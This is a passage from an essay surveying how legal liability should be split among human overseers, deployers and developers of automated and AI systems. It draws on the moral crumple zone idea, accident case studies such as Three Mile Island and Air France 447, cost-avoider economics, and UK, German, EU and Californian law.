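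One objection is that a buffer created by bad design should be fixed by better design. Cummings was writing for interface designers and did not propose suing users. She expects accountability to come mostly from an organisation's structure and policies. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people take less responsibility for a task when they share it. Jovchevski and colleagues propose design tools that prompt operators to reflect, and they do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

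A defender can answer that design and liability work together. An interface can show a doctor the evidence against its recommendation, but she still has to read it, and she may be more likely to if she will have to justify her decision. Cummings cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of automation bias. But the participants did not face a lawsuit, and a weekly meeting where doctors explain a few of their decisions to colleagues might have the same effect. The agency argument therefore supports accountability more clearly than liability.

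### Consent

Perhaps an overseer should be liable simply because she agreed to be. The consent argument assumes that she accepted the role freely, that someone warned her about its risks, and that a person who knowingly accepts a role should bear the burdens that come with it. On these assumptions, holding her liable is fair even if it deters nobody. The argument seems stronger if she is paid, as a safety driver is, or benefits from the machine, as a private motorist does.

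Matthias writes that an operator who uses a machine according to its specification signals that she accepts responsibility for it. Champagne and Tonkens go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, arguing that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for the actions of autonomous robots. A general who did this would, by her own agreement, be responsible for whatever the robots later did.

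Consent means less if the overseer had no good alternative. A clerk whose employer installs a new AI system may have to supervise it or lose her job. Soldiers have even less choice. A commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, describes a bind for operators of armed robots, who would be insubordinate if they approved an attack too slowly but would break the rules meant to ensure human control if they approved it without enough thought. Pay does not solve this problem unless it reflects the risk, and $25 an hour hardly compensates a safety driver for the risk of a $300,000 judgment.

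Matthias's account is also a problem for the argument. No manual can list the mistakes a learning machine will make, so its operator would be accepting responsibility for almost anything. Champagne and Tonkens's proposal allows such open-ended responsibility, but only for someone of high standing who volunteers, which does not describe a junior radiologist.

The best reply is to narrow what the overseer agreed to. A driver who turns on a Level 2 system agrees to watch the road, not to answer for every fault in its software. If she texts, she breaks a commitment that she understood and could easily have kept. On this reading, consent justifies holding her liable for failing to watch the road, but she would owe nothing if she watched properly and still could not prevent the crash.

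### What the view assumes about people

The case for liability depends on two empirical claims. The first is that an attentive overseer can detect the machine's failures in time to act. This is plausible for a lorry in plain view, but doubtful for a hidden pattern in a scan or for AI agents, which AIhub, a site about AI research, describes as acting faster than human oversight can intercept. If overseers cannot detect the failures, liability has no useful deterrent effect, and overseers who agree to watch for failures are promising something they cannot do. The answerability argument still holds in a weaker form, because an overseer can explain why she relied on the machine.

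The second claim is that liability improves how overseers behave. The deterrence argument depends on this directly, and the agency argument depends on it to show that the prospect of a penalty makes people use their own judgement. The consent argument does not depend on it, and neither does the answerability argument, since a victim may deserve an explanation even if giving it improves nobody's conduct. To test the claim, a researcher would have to compare overseers who face a penalty with similar overseers who do not, and count how many of the machine's errors each group catches. Measuring the time they spend on each case would be a poor substitute, because a doctor worried about a lawsuit might spend the extra minutes on her notes instead of checking the machine's output.

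## The moral crumple zone and the case against blaming the overseer

A threat of punishment can make an overseer more careful only if more care would have prevented the harm. Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the people who take the blame often had little control over what went wrong. Her 2019 article grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a 2015 working paper she wrote with Tim Hwang on the history of autopilot lawsuits.

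Courts ruled on the use of autopilots long before the current concern about AI. In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a case about a mid-air collision, a federal judge held that the people in charge of a plane on autopilot still had to keep a proper lookout. Since then, some control has passed to the people who design, certify and maintain the autopilot's software, but the pilot's duty has stayed the same.

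Elish sees a contradiction in how regulators and engineers treat the machine as safer than the human until something goes wrong, then expect the human to be safer than the machine. People are bad at taking over at the last minute, especially if years of automated flying have left them out of practice. When they fail, reporters focus more on whoever last touched the controls than on the engineers and managers who set up the situation.

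A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article about the Airbus A320, an airliner whose computers sit between the pilot's controls and the wings. In it, an expert promised that the plane would protect everyone on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After a crash, people who believed this would naturally ask what the pilot did wrong.

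In her account, this can happen without anyone planning it. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her objection is to who gets the blame for the accidents that remain, and she uses two of them to make her case.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a blocked pipe when they accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a reactor's core stays hot after a shutdown and still needs cooling.

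Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain out through it. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because staff had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. According to Elish, the core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted. No deaths have been directly attributed to the accident.

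The operators' mistake makes more sense given what they could see. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so they had to infer it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The tank looked full because water was surging up through it towards the open valve. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. Dozens of alarms were going off at the same time.

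The operators did miss some clues. They discounted the unusual heat of the pipe below the relief valve because the valve had leaked before. Elish writes that nothing in the control room showed that the backup valves were closed, but the panel did have lights for them, although a maintenance tag covered one.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish also cites an Associated Press story that said the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control.

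The official inquiry was more balanced than the headlines. The *Report Of The President's Commission* on the accident at Three Mile Island called inappropriate operator action the major factor, but traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It held the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator responsible for these problems, and concluded that an accident like this was "eventually inevitable". GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time.

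One earlier incident is especially good evidence for Elish's argument. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut the emergency water because the pressurizer looked full. They found the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so the core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation when two crews at different plants make the same mistake with the same equipment.

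The criminal case that followed was against the utility, Metropolitan Edison, which pleaded guilty in 1984 to using inaccurate leak tests before the accident. Prosecutors did not charge the operators on shift with causing the meltdown, so the operators were a moral crumple zone much more in the press than in court.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. At about 2 a.m. the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots took over. Ten minutes later, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure the aircraft's speed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected.

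The faulty readings also made the flight computers switch from "normal law", under which they override any command that would make the plane stall, to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

According to BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the co-pilot who was flying pitched the plane up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and it climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded for 54 seconds. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot kept raising it. His colleague asked him several times to descend and briefly took control. When the captain returned, the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the ocean less than three minutes later.

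This crew had better information than the operators at Three Mile Island. Within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, the second co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the disconnection.

Other signals misled the pilots. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the plane did not directly display the angle at which its wings met the air. When this angle became extreme, the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The two control sticks also did not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

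All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. But the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). The Flight Safety Foundation quotes BEA's explanation that the first, excessive stick movements came from startle and shock when the autopilot disconnected.

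BEA's 2012 final report named several causes, including the probes, the training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots. Elish found that American news outlets focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the probes. Air France had not yet replaced those on this plane. AVweb reports that EASA, the European regulator, had confirmed that the failure was severe but decided not to require the change.

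### The trials of Air France and Airbus

French investigating judges dismissed a manslaughter case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, the year Elish's article appeared. Families and pilots' unions appealed, and the companies went on trial in 2022. A Paris court acquitted both in April 2023 (Insurance Journal, *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash*, 2023). It found that Airbus had been negligent in four ways, including by not ordering the replacement of the probes and by giving pilots less detail about the faults on a cockpit display than ground engineers were receiving. Air France had failed to remind its pilots of earlier incidents. But the judge said that a probable causal link was not enough for a conviction. The companies remained civilly liable for the damage.

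The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the verdict on 21 May 2026 and fined each company €225,000, the maximum. The two courts found similar faults but treated causation differently. The appeal judges reasoned that a fault can support a conviction even if it is only one cause of a death, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*. Airbus knew of 20 earlier cases of icing at high altitude and had underestimated the danger. Air France had not trained its pilots for a failure that looked like several failures at once. On this view, the companies' faults caused the crew's confusion, so that confusion could not break the link between those faults and the crash.

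The appeal court did not rule out piloting errors. Yet ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them", and that the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". These statements are hard to reconcile with a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. A finding of shared responsibility would have been easier to defend.

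The convictions are not final because both companies have appealed to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial.

These trials are weak evidence against Elish's argument that pilots absorb the blame. The defendants were an airline and a manufacturer, but the pilots had died, so prosecutors could not have charged them. In an earlier Air France crash, the captain survived and was convicted. In 1988 he flew a new A320 too low and too slowly over an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, and hit some trees. Three passengers died. The French courts sentenced him to prison for manslaughter, and they also convicted the co-pilot, two airline officials and the president of the flying club behind the show. Airbus was not a defendant,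 but French law did not allow the prosecution of companies until 1994. The captain had chosen to fly that low, so he may have deserved his conviction.

French law treats the person at the controls more harshly than other individuals. Since 2000, someone who only indirectly contributed to a death is guilty of manslaughter only if their fault was deliberate or serious, whereas someone who directly caused it can be guilty through ordinary carelessness. A surviving pilot is therefore easier to convict than an engineer who misjudged a probe. The higher threshold does not protect companies, which helps explain why prosecutors pursued them and no executives. That angered Nelson Faria Marinho, the head of a Brazilian victims' association, whose son died in the crash. He told reporters he wanted prison sentences, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

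The trials weaken Elish's claim that a moral crumple zone keeps the technology "faultless" in people's eyes. After this crash, regulators changed the rules on speed sensors and pilot training, and a court eventually convicted the manufacturer. Her claim about the early blame is better supported, since the companies blamed the pilots throughout the proceedings and the appeal court's judgment in the crew's favour came almost 17 years after the crash. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026) puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue.

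The Air France 447 case may not remain an exception in French courts. In September 2026 a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, and fined it €225,000, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026).

### Therac-25 and Elish's conditions

Elish says that not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. If a technician corrected a typing mistake quickly, a software fault could make the machine fire a beam far stronger than prescribed. The screen then indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the technician might press a key and fire again. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline blamed a computer mistake.

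She identifies three differences between the Therac-25 accidents and her other two cases. The Therac-25 accidents came to light slowly, so the manufacturer was already the main suspect when reporters arrived. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction until patients complained of pain, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447 knew that something was wrong. The Therac-25 also failed to do what its designers intended, while she thinks the system as a whole performed as designed in the other two accidents. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely when an accident gets immediate publicity, the operator had some chance to intervene, and no obvious product defect explains the harm.

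The first condition is the weakest. Elish says the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, but the first known overdose was in June 1985 and the headline she cites appeared a year later, in June 1986. The slow investigation also depended on the technician and physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, who worked out how to reproduce the error and so had evidence against the manufacturer. With a less helpful physicist, the technician might have had a much harder time.

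The Post Office scandal described earlier fits her conditions even less well. The Horizon software was defective, and for years there was little publicity, but the subpostmasters still took the blame. They could not see the software's errors, and the English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Hidden defects can protect an operator, as they did with the Therac-25, but only if someone finds them. Otherwise, the operator's conduct may be the only explanation available.

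### From accidents to everyday decisions

Elish's cases are accidents that left wreckage to examine. Other writers have applied similar ideas to routine decisions, where the overseer's role is usually to approve them and the harm may be a refused benefit or a wrong diagnosis.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human rubber-stamps a machine's decisions. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation on social media. Wagner worries mainly that many rules apply either to humans or to machines, so adding a token human can exempt a decision from the rules for machines. For example, the EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that restriction could stop applying if an official clicks "approve" after four seconds. The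 EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Wagner would keep the human overseer, and he proposes criteria for meaningful oversight, such as enough time, suitable qualifications, access to the relevant information and the authority to change the outcome. It is hard to justify blaming an overseer who lacks these, and she offers little protection to the person affected by the decision.

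*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds two problems. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because a human is supposedly there to catch the errors. Agencies and vendors can then shift accountability to front-line staff. Green would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. The evidence that people struggle to provide this oversight is much stronger than the evidence that staff get the blame, since a policy document does not show whom an agency will discipline after a mistake.

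Green's concern is still current. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American states are adding human review requirements to their rules on government AI. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more and later missed even obvious errors. A reviewer could therefore be competent when she starts the job and much worse at it a year later, while her name is still on every decision.

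*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, traces the problem to vague laws. Lawmakers often respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a person without specifying that person's role. The role might be to correct errors, give reasons, treat people with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. These jobs need different people and different resources. A nurse may be very good at explaining an algorithm's decision kindly to a patient without being able to check the algorithm. If the hospital later blames her for missing the algorithm's errors, she becomes a crumple zone because nobody defined her job. The paper recommends regulating the human and the machine as one system.

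Lawton and colleagues, who introduced the term "liability sink", apply the argument to medicine. They think the usual design reduces a clinician to sense-checking the AI's recommendation, while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. An error could also make her a "second victim", traumatised by the harm to her patient. They suggest that the AI could give the clinician and patient information to help them decide for themselves, instead of recommending a treatment. This would give her more control over the decision she answers for.

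Lawton and colleagues describe a risk whose size is hard to judge because there are few court decisions on clinical AI. Doctors may often bear less liability than the term "liability sink" suggests, because negligence law excuses errors that no reasonable doctor could have noticed, though this may be little comfort to a doctor who has to prove it in court.

### Telling a crumple zone from fair blame

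The obvious objection is that overseers are sometimes careless. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, had neither a confusing display nor an impossible workload. Elish does not deny that operators make real mistakes, and she writes that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse.

More fundamentally, "limited control" describes almost everyone. An investigator who looks far enough back will always find another contributor, such as the machine's designer or the designer's manager. If that were enough to excuse the operator, no operator would ever be at fault. Elish defines a moral crumple zone as a misattribution of responsibility, which implies that a correct attribution exists, but she does not say how to find it.

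Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recommend assuming that operators generally act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. This is a sensible rule for preventing accidents, because an investigator who stops at "pilot error" will not fix a misleading display. But it does not establish that a particular operator acted well. Elish notes that in 1974 Jerome Lederer, an American expert on air accidents, suggested replacing "pilot error" with several categories, including errors induced by the aircraft's design, errors from ignorance and deliberate departures from good practice. His suggestion is more useful because only some of these categories would justify blame.

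The most useful evidence for sorting a case into the right category is how similar people behaved in the same situation. The earlier incident at Davis-Besse suggests that the operators at Three Mile Island were unlucky in their equipment and training. The evidence from Air France 447 is less favourable to the crew, since none of the 20 earlier icing incidents ended in a crash. But those crews may have had calmer weather or a captain in his seat, so a fairer test would put many pilots with the same training into a simulator and surprise them with the same failure.

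Investigators should also ask what the operator could see at the time, and in what form. A reading that was on the panel but hidden behind a tag or lost among dozens of alarms counts for less than one in plain view. It also matters whether the operator caused the lapse by her own choice, as a driver does by starting a film, or was under pressure from her employer, like a reviewer rushing to meet a quota. Investigators cannot determine this from time stamps alone, but they often can from staffing records and emails about targets.

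The organisation's conduct is a separate matter from the operator's. If a company knew about a fault and delayed a cheap repair, it deserves blame, but the operator may deserve some as well. Blaming one party more does not require blaming the other less, although damages are often a fixed sum, which is why juries divide them by percentage. A case is a crumple zone in Elish's sense only if the operator takes more than her share and people who had more control take less.

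Elish's two main cases cannot show how often operators are blamed for accidents they had little control over, because she chose well-known accidents that illustrate her idea. A better test would start with every serious accident involving a certain kind of automation over, say, twenty years. Researchers who had not seen the press coverage or the verdicts would rate how much control each party had, then compare the ratings with who lost a job, a licence, money or their freedom. If operators regularly suffered penalties out of proportion to their control, Elish's idea would hold for penalties as well as press coverage. If the penalties matched the ratings, the moral crumple zone would mostly describe how people talk about accidents in the first few weeks.

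## The case for placing liability on those who control the system

A third group of writers, mostly lawyers and economists, would assign liability according to what each party could have done to prevent the harm. The developer controls the design and the deployer controls the overseer's workload, but the overseer often controls only her own attention. She would therefore be liable for little more than reading her messages at the wheel or approving a recommendation she could see was wrong. Most of the liability would fall on the developer and the deployer, who have more ways to prevent harm.

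Part of the appeal is fairness, but the more precise argument comes from economics.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. One way to do this is to hold liable the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of the book but accepts this simplification as a useful starting point. Calabresi also counted the cost of running the legal system, so a rule that needs years of expert testimony can be a bad one even if it blames the right party.

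Suppose an AI system that reads medical scans fails ten times a year, and each uncaught failure costs a patient $100,000. The developer could cut the failures to three with a fix that costs $150,000 a year. The doctor who oversees the system could catch 60% of its failures, but the extra attention would cost her $300,000 a year in time and effort.

| Who takes care | Uncaught failures a year | Harm | Cost of care | Total |
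|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Overseer only | 4 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Developer only | 3 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | 1.2 | $120,000 | $450,000 | $570,000 |
| Both, if attention costs $50,000 | 1.2 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |

If only the overseer is liable, she pays attention, because $300,000 of effort saves her $600,000 in damages. The developer owes nothing for the failures and has no reason to fix them, so the total cost is $700,000. If only the developer is liable, it spends $150,000 on a fix to avoid $700,000 in damages, the overseer makes no extra effort, and the total cost falls to $450,000. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider. After the fix, the overseer's attention would be wasteful, because she would spend $300,000 to prevent $180,000 of harm.

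If attention costs only $50,000, it is best for both the overseer and the developer to take care. Attention may cost this little for a driver who only has to leave her phone in her bag. The law could encourage both to take care by making the overseer pay for failures she could have caught at a reasonable cost, and the developer pay for the rest. The overseer would then spend $50,000 to avoid $180,000 in damages, and the developer would spend $150,000 to cut its own damages from $400,000 to $120,000.

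Suppose instead that the overseer can catch only 20% of the failures, and that catching them still costs her $300,000. Her effort would prevent $200,000 of harm, so even if she were liable for every failure, she would do better to make no effort and pay the damages. The total stays at $1,000,000. Her liability moves money to the patients without making anyone safer, which is the closest this model comes to a moral crumple zone.

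The hospital, as deployer, may be the reason she catches so few failures. If it could spend $100,000 on extra staff, and she could then catch 60% of them with $50,000 of effort, the total cost would be $420,000 when all three parties took care. That is slightly less than with the developer's fix alone. But only the hospital can hire the staff, and it has a reason to do so only if it has to pay for some of the failures.

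### When the price passes the cost back

All of these figures assume that prices and contracts do not shift costs between the parties, but in practice they often do. Suppose that the overseer alone is liable, but that she buys the system herself and knows how often it fails. The original version costs her $700,000 a year in effort and damages. The improved version would cost her $300,000, because it would fail only three times and looking for those failures would no longer be worth the effort. She would pay up to $400,000 more for a fix that costs the developer $150,000, so the developer would make the fix even though no court could order it to pay anything.

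Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, reach the same result with a formal model. A company chooses the accuracy and price of an AI adviser. A user, such as a doctor, decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction, and then decides how much effort to put into judging whether to act on it. A bad decision can harm someone else. If the user knows how accurate the system is, the best rule makes her fully liable, because the price she is willing to pay gives the company the right incentive to invest in accuracy. This is nearly the opposite of the view that liability should fall mainly on developers.

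The result changes if the user overrates the system. She then makes too little effort, because she thinks errors are rarer than they are. The company also invests too little in accuracy if she underestimates the value of an improvement, and too much if she overestimates it. In the scan example, a doctor who believed the system failed once a year would expect a fix to save her at most $100,000, so she would not pay $150,000 for it.

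Making the company bear part of the liability can help in these cases, but not always, because it leaves the user with less at stake and she may think less carefully. If the company responds by making the system more accurate, she may think less carefully still. If the company bore all the liability, the user in the model would make no effort. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore support sharing liability under certain conditions, rather than shifting all of it to the company. They also cite mixed evidence on whether people overrate AI. One study found that managers relied on it too much, while another found that radiologists used it too little.

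Their model fits a self-employed doctor better than an employed one. A hospital radiologist does not choose the software or negotiate its price, and she could not pay $1,000,000 in damages. The hospital could bargain on her behalf, but it has little reason to do so if she is the one held liable. According to Obidzinski and Oytana, work by Hay and Spier suggests that when a user cannot pay in full, the manufacturer should share the liability.

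The developer may also sell its software on condition that the hospital indemnifies it, meaning that the hospital reimburses any damages the developer has to pay to patients. A large hospital chain might refuse this term or demand a lower price. A small clinic would probably sign, and the developer would then have much less reason to make the fix. Whom the law makes liable therefore matters most where the buyer is small or badly informed.

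### Making carmakers pay for every crash

Most of the economic writing on this question concerns cars. Abraham and Rabin (2018), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, propose that manufacturers pay for nearly all bodily injuries that arise from the operation of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles, which do not need a human to take over. Victims would claim from a national fund that manufacturers contribute to. They would not have to prove a defect, but they would lose the right to sue over one. The fund would cover medical bills and lost wages, plus fixed amounts for serious pain and suffering. Abraham and Rabin compare the scheme to workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits by injured workers against their employers about a century ago. The scheme would start when about 25% of registered vehicles were at Level 4 or 5.

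The manufacturer designs the driving system or buys it from a supplier, whereas the owner only decides to buy the car and ride in it. If the manufacturer pays for crashes, it can compare their cost with that of a new safety feature. It also has a reason to research accidents that nobody yet knows how to prevent. The price of the car would include the expected cost of its crashes, so people would buy fewer of a dangerous model.

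Abraham and Rabin also want to avoid trials about software defects. In American law, a claim over a defective design usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. This is hard to prove if the software revises itself as it collects data from the road, and the code may be a trade secret. They also think insurance leaves drivers with little financial reason to be careful.

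Their scheme leaves out Level 3 cars. At that level, a crash might result from the system, a careless takeover or both, and they consider sorting out such cases "a game not worth the candle". The case for manufacturer liability is therefore clearest for cars with no overseer. Drivers who supervise a Level 2 system, or who must take over from a Level 3 system, would stay under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* proposes making carmakers responsible for crashes involving any car on public roads, even one with no automation, because they are in the best position to reduce and insure the costs. Talley's *Automatorts* concludes instead that familiar negligence rules can deal efficiently with crashes between automated and human-driven cars, though courts would have to rethink what counts as fault for both.

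Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to strict manufacturer liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm that its cars cause even if they have no defect. Suppose two driverless cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. Each manufacturer pays the other car's owner, then recovers its expected payments from its own customers, which Shavell thinks it would do through a charge per mile. Each owner is fully compensated for her loss but has paid $25,000 in these charges, so she ends up $25,000 worse off, as she would with no liability at all.

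In both situations, the accident costs each owner $25,000 although the total harm is $50,000, so neither has enough reason to demand a safer car or to travel less. Shavell proposes making manufacturers pay the damages to the state. Each owner would then pay $25,000 through the charges and bear her own $25,000 loss, so she would face the full $50,000 cost of the accident.

Shavell's objection depends on the owners both paying for the risk and suffering from it. It has little force when a hospital's software misses a patient's tumour, because without liability neither the hospital nor the developer would bear any of the patient's loss. It is also weaker when a car hits a pedestrian. Like Abraham and Rabin, Shavell is writing about cars with no overseer, and his rule would leave accident victims to rely on their own insurance.

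### When the deployer has more control

Liability based on control does not always fall on the developer. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue favours a compensation scheme similar to workers' compensation for physical harm from AI under certain conditions, including that it is reasonable to build insurance against the remaining risk into the product's price. He reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal AI, where either the developer or the adviser using the system may be the cheapest cost avoider.

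The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* gives the example of a broker that uses a general-purpose AI model. The broker probably has staff whose job is to prevent breaches of securities law, whereas the developer may not know what the broker uses the model for. It would be cheaper for the broker to check the model's output than for the developer to anticipate every use. This argument supports liability for the firm, which can set up a compliance team, but not the same liability for a junior employee who approves whatever the model produces.

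### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the clearest attempt to transfer legal responsibility along with control. The government authorises a car's self-driving feature and names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for how the car drives. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the standard is that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation must also specify how to turn the feature on and off and where it can operate. A driver can therefore find out when she is responsible, which is unclear under a duty to "stay in control".

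While the feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she does not commit an offence if the car drives unlawfully, for example by going through a red light. This immunity covers only criminal liability, and it does not excuse her from other duties, such as having insurance.

The main exception concerns takeover requests, which the Act calls "transition demands". When the car asks her to take control, she has a set period to do it. She keeps her immunity if the car hits a cyclist while still driving itself during that period, but loses it if she has not responded by the end. To get authorisation, the company has to show that the car allows enough time and can deal safely with a user who does not respond. This is fairer than expecting someone to take over in the last second before a crash, though a user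 who has fallen asleep can still be liable.

A regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and the company can commit an offence if it withholds safety information, but it is not prosecuted in the driver's place. A car that travels without a user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator to oversee it, according to a law firm's summary of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

Compensation falls under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*. The car's insurer pays people injured while the car is driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A pedestrian does not have to prove a software defect, because the insurer has to do that. The person in the driver's seat can usually claim too, unless the accident happened wholly because she negligently let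 the car drive itself when that was inappropriate.

In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxis from spring 2026 and planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, so section 47 does not yet help anyone. It will never help the driver of a Level 2 car, because such a car does not count as driving itself.

### Germany's drivers and technical supervisors

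German law gives the person in the driver's seat less protection. Since 2017 it has allowed the driver of a Level 3 car to take her attention off the road. But she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts her, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. She is still legally the driver while the system is steering.

After a crash, the main liability falls on the car's keeper, usually the owner, who must compensate victims regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance covers this. For deaths and injuries caused by an automated driving function, the law doubles the maximum liability from €5 million to €10 million. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she was not at fault. The car must record when control passed between her and the system and when the system prompted her to take over, and she may be able to use this data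 as proof. The victim or an insurer may later bring a claim against the manufacturer.

A 2021 law added the remote "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles in approved areas. She does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, but she must be able to switch it off, approve a manoeuvre it proposes when stuck, respond to warnings about its condition, and contact the passengers if it stops. The keeper has to insure her. A victim who sues her has to prove that she was negligent, whereas a driver has to prove that he was careful. This suits her limited control, because a supervisor who ignored a warning for ten minutes would have failed at something she could do, unlike one who received no warning.

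### The EU's Product Liability Directive and California's AB 316

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was not at fault, and a business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as if it had made the product. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic program might therefore take on the manufacturer's liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product is defective if a company refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, as long as the victim shows that a defect is likely.

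The most important rule for overseers is that the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount when a defect and someone else's carelessness together cause the harm. Suppose a defective program misses a tumour, a careless radiologist misses it too, and the patient loses €500,000. The patient can claim all of it from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. The 1985 directive already had this rule, but it is more useful to patients now that software clearly counts as a product.

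In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the European rule, the victims of a similar crash could claim full compensation from a manufacturer whose defective car contributed to it. An injured driver has less protection, because a court can reduce or reject her claim if her own carelessness contributed.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to some property and data, but a person who loses a job or a loan because of biased software cannot claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but withdrew it in February 2025. Claims against a bank that used a faulty system will therefore depend mostly on national law.

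California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This closes the most basic form of the responsibility gap, but a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that another person was at fault.

California's AB 316 prevents both developers and users of an AI system, including overseers, from defending themselves by blaming the system's autonomy. A developer can still argue that the overseer was at fault. The law does not decide who had more control, so a jury could still assign most of the fault to the doctor who clicked "approve".

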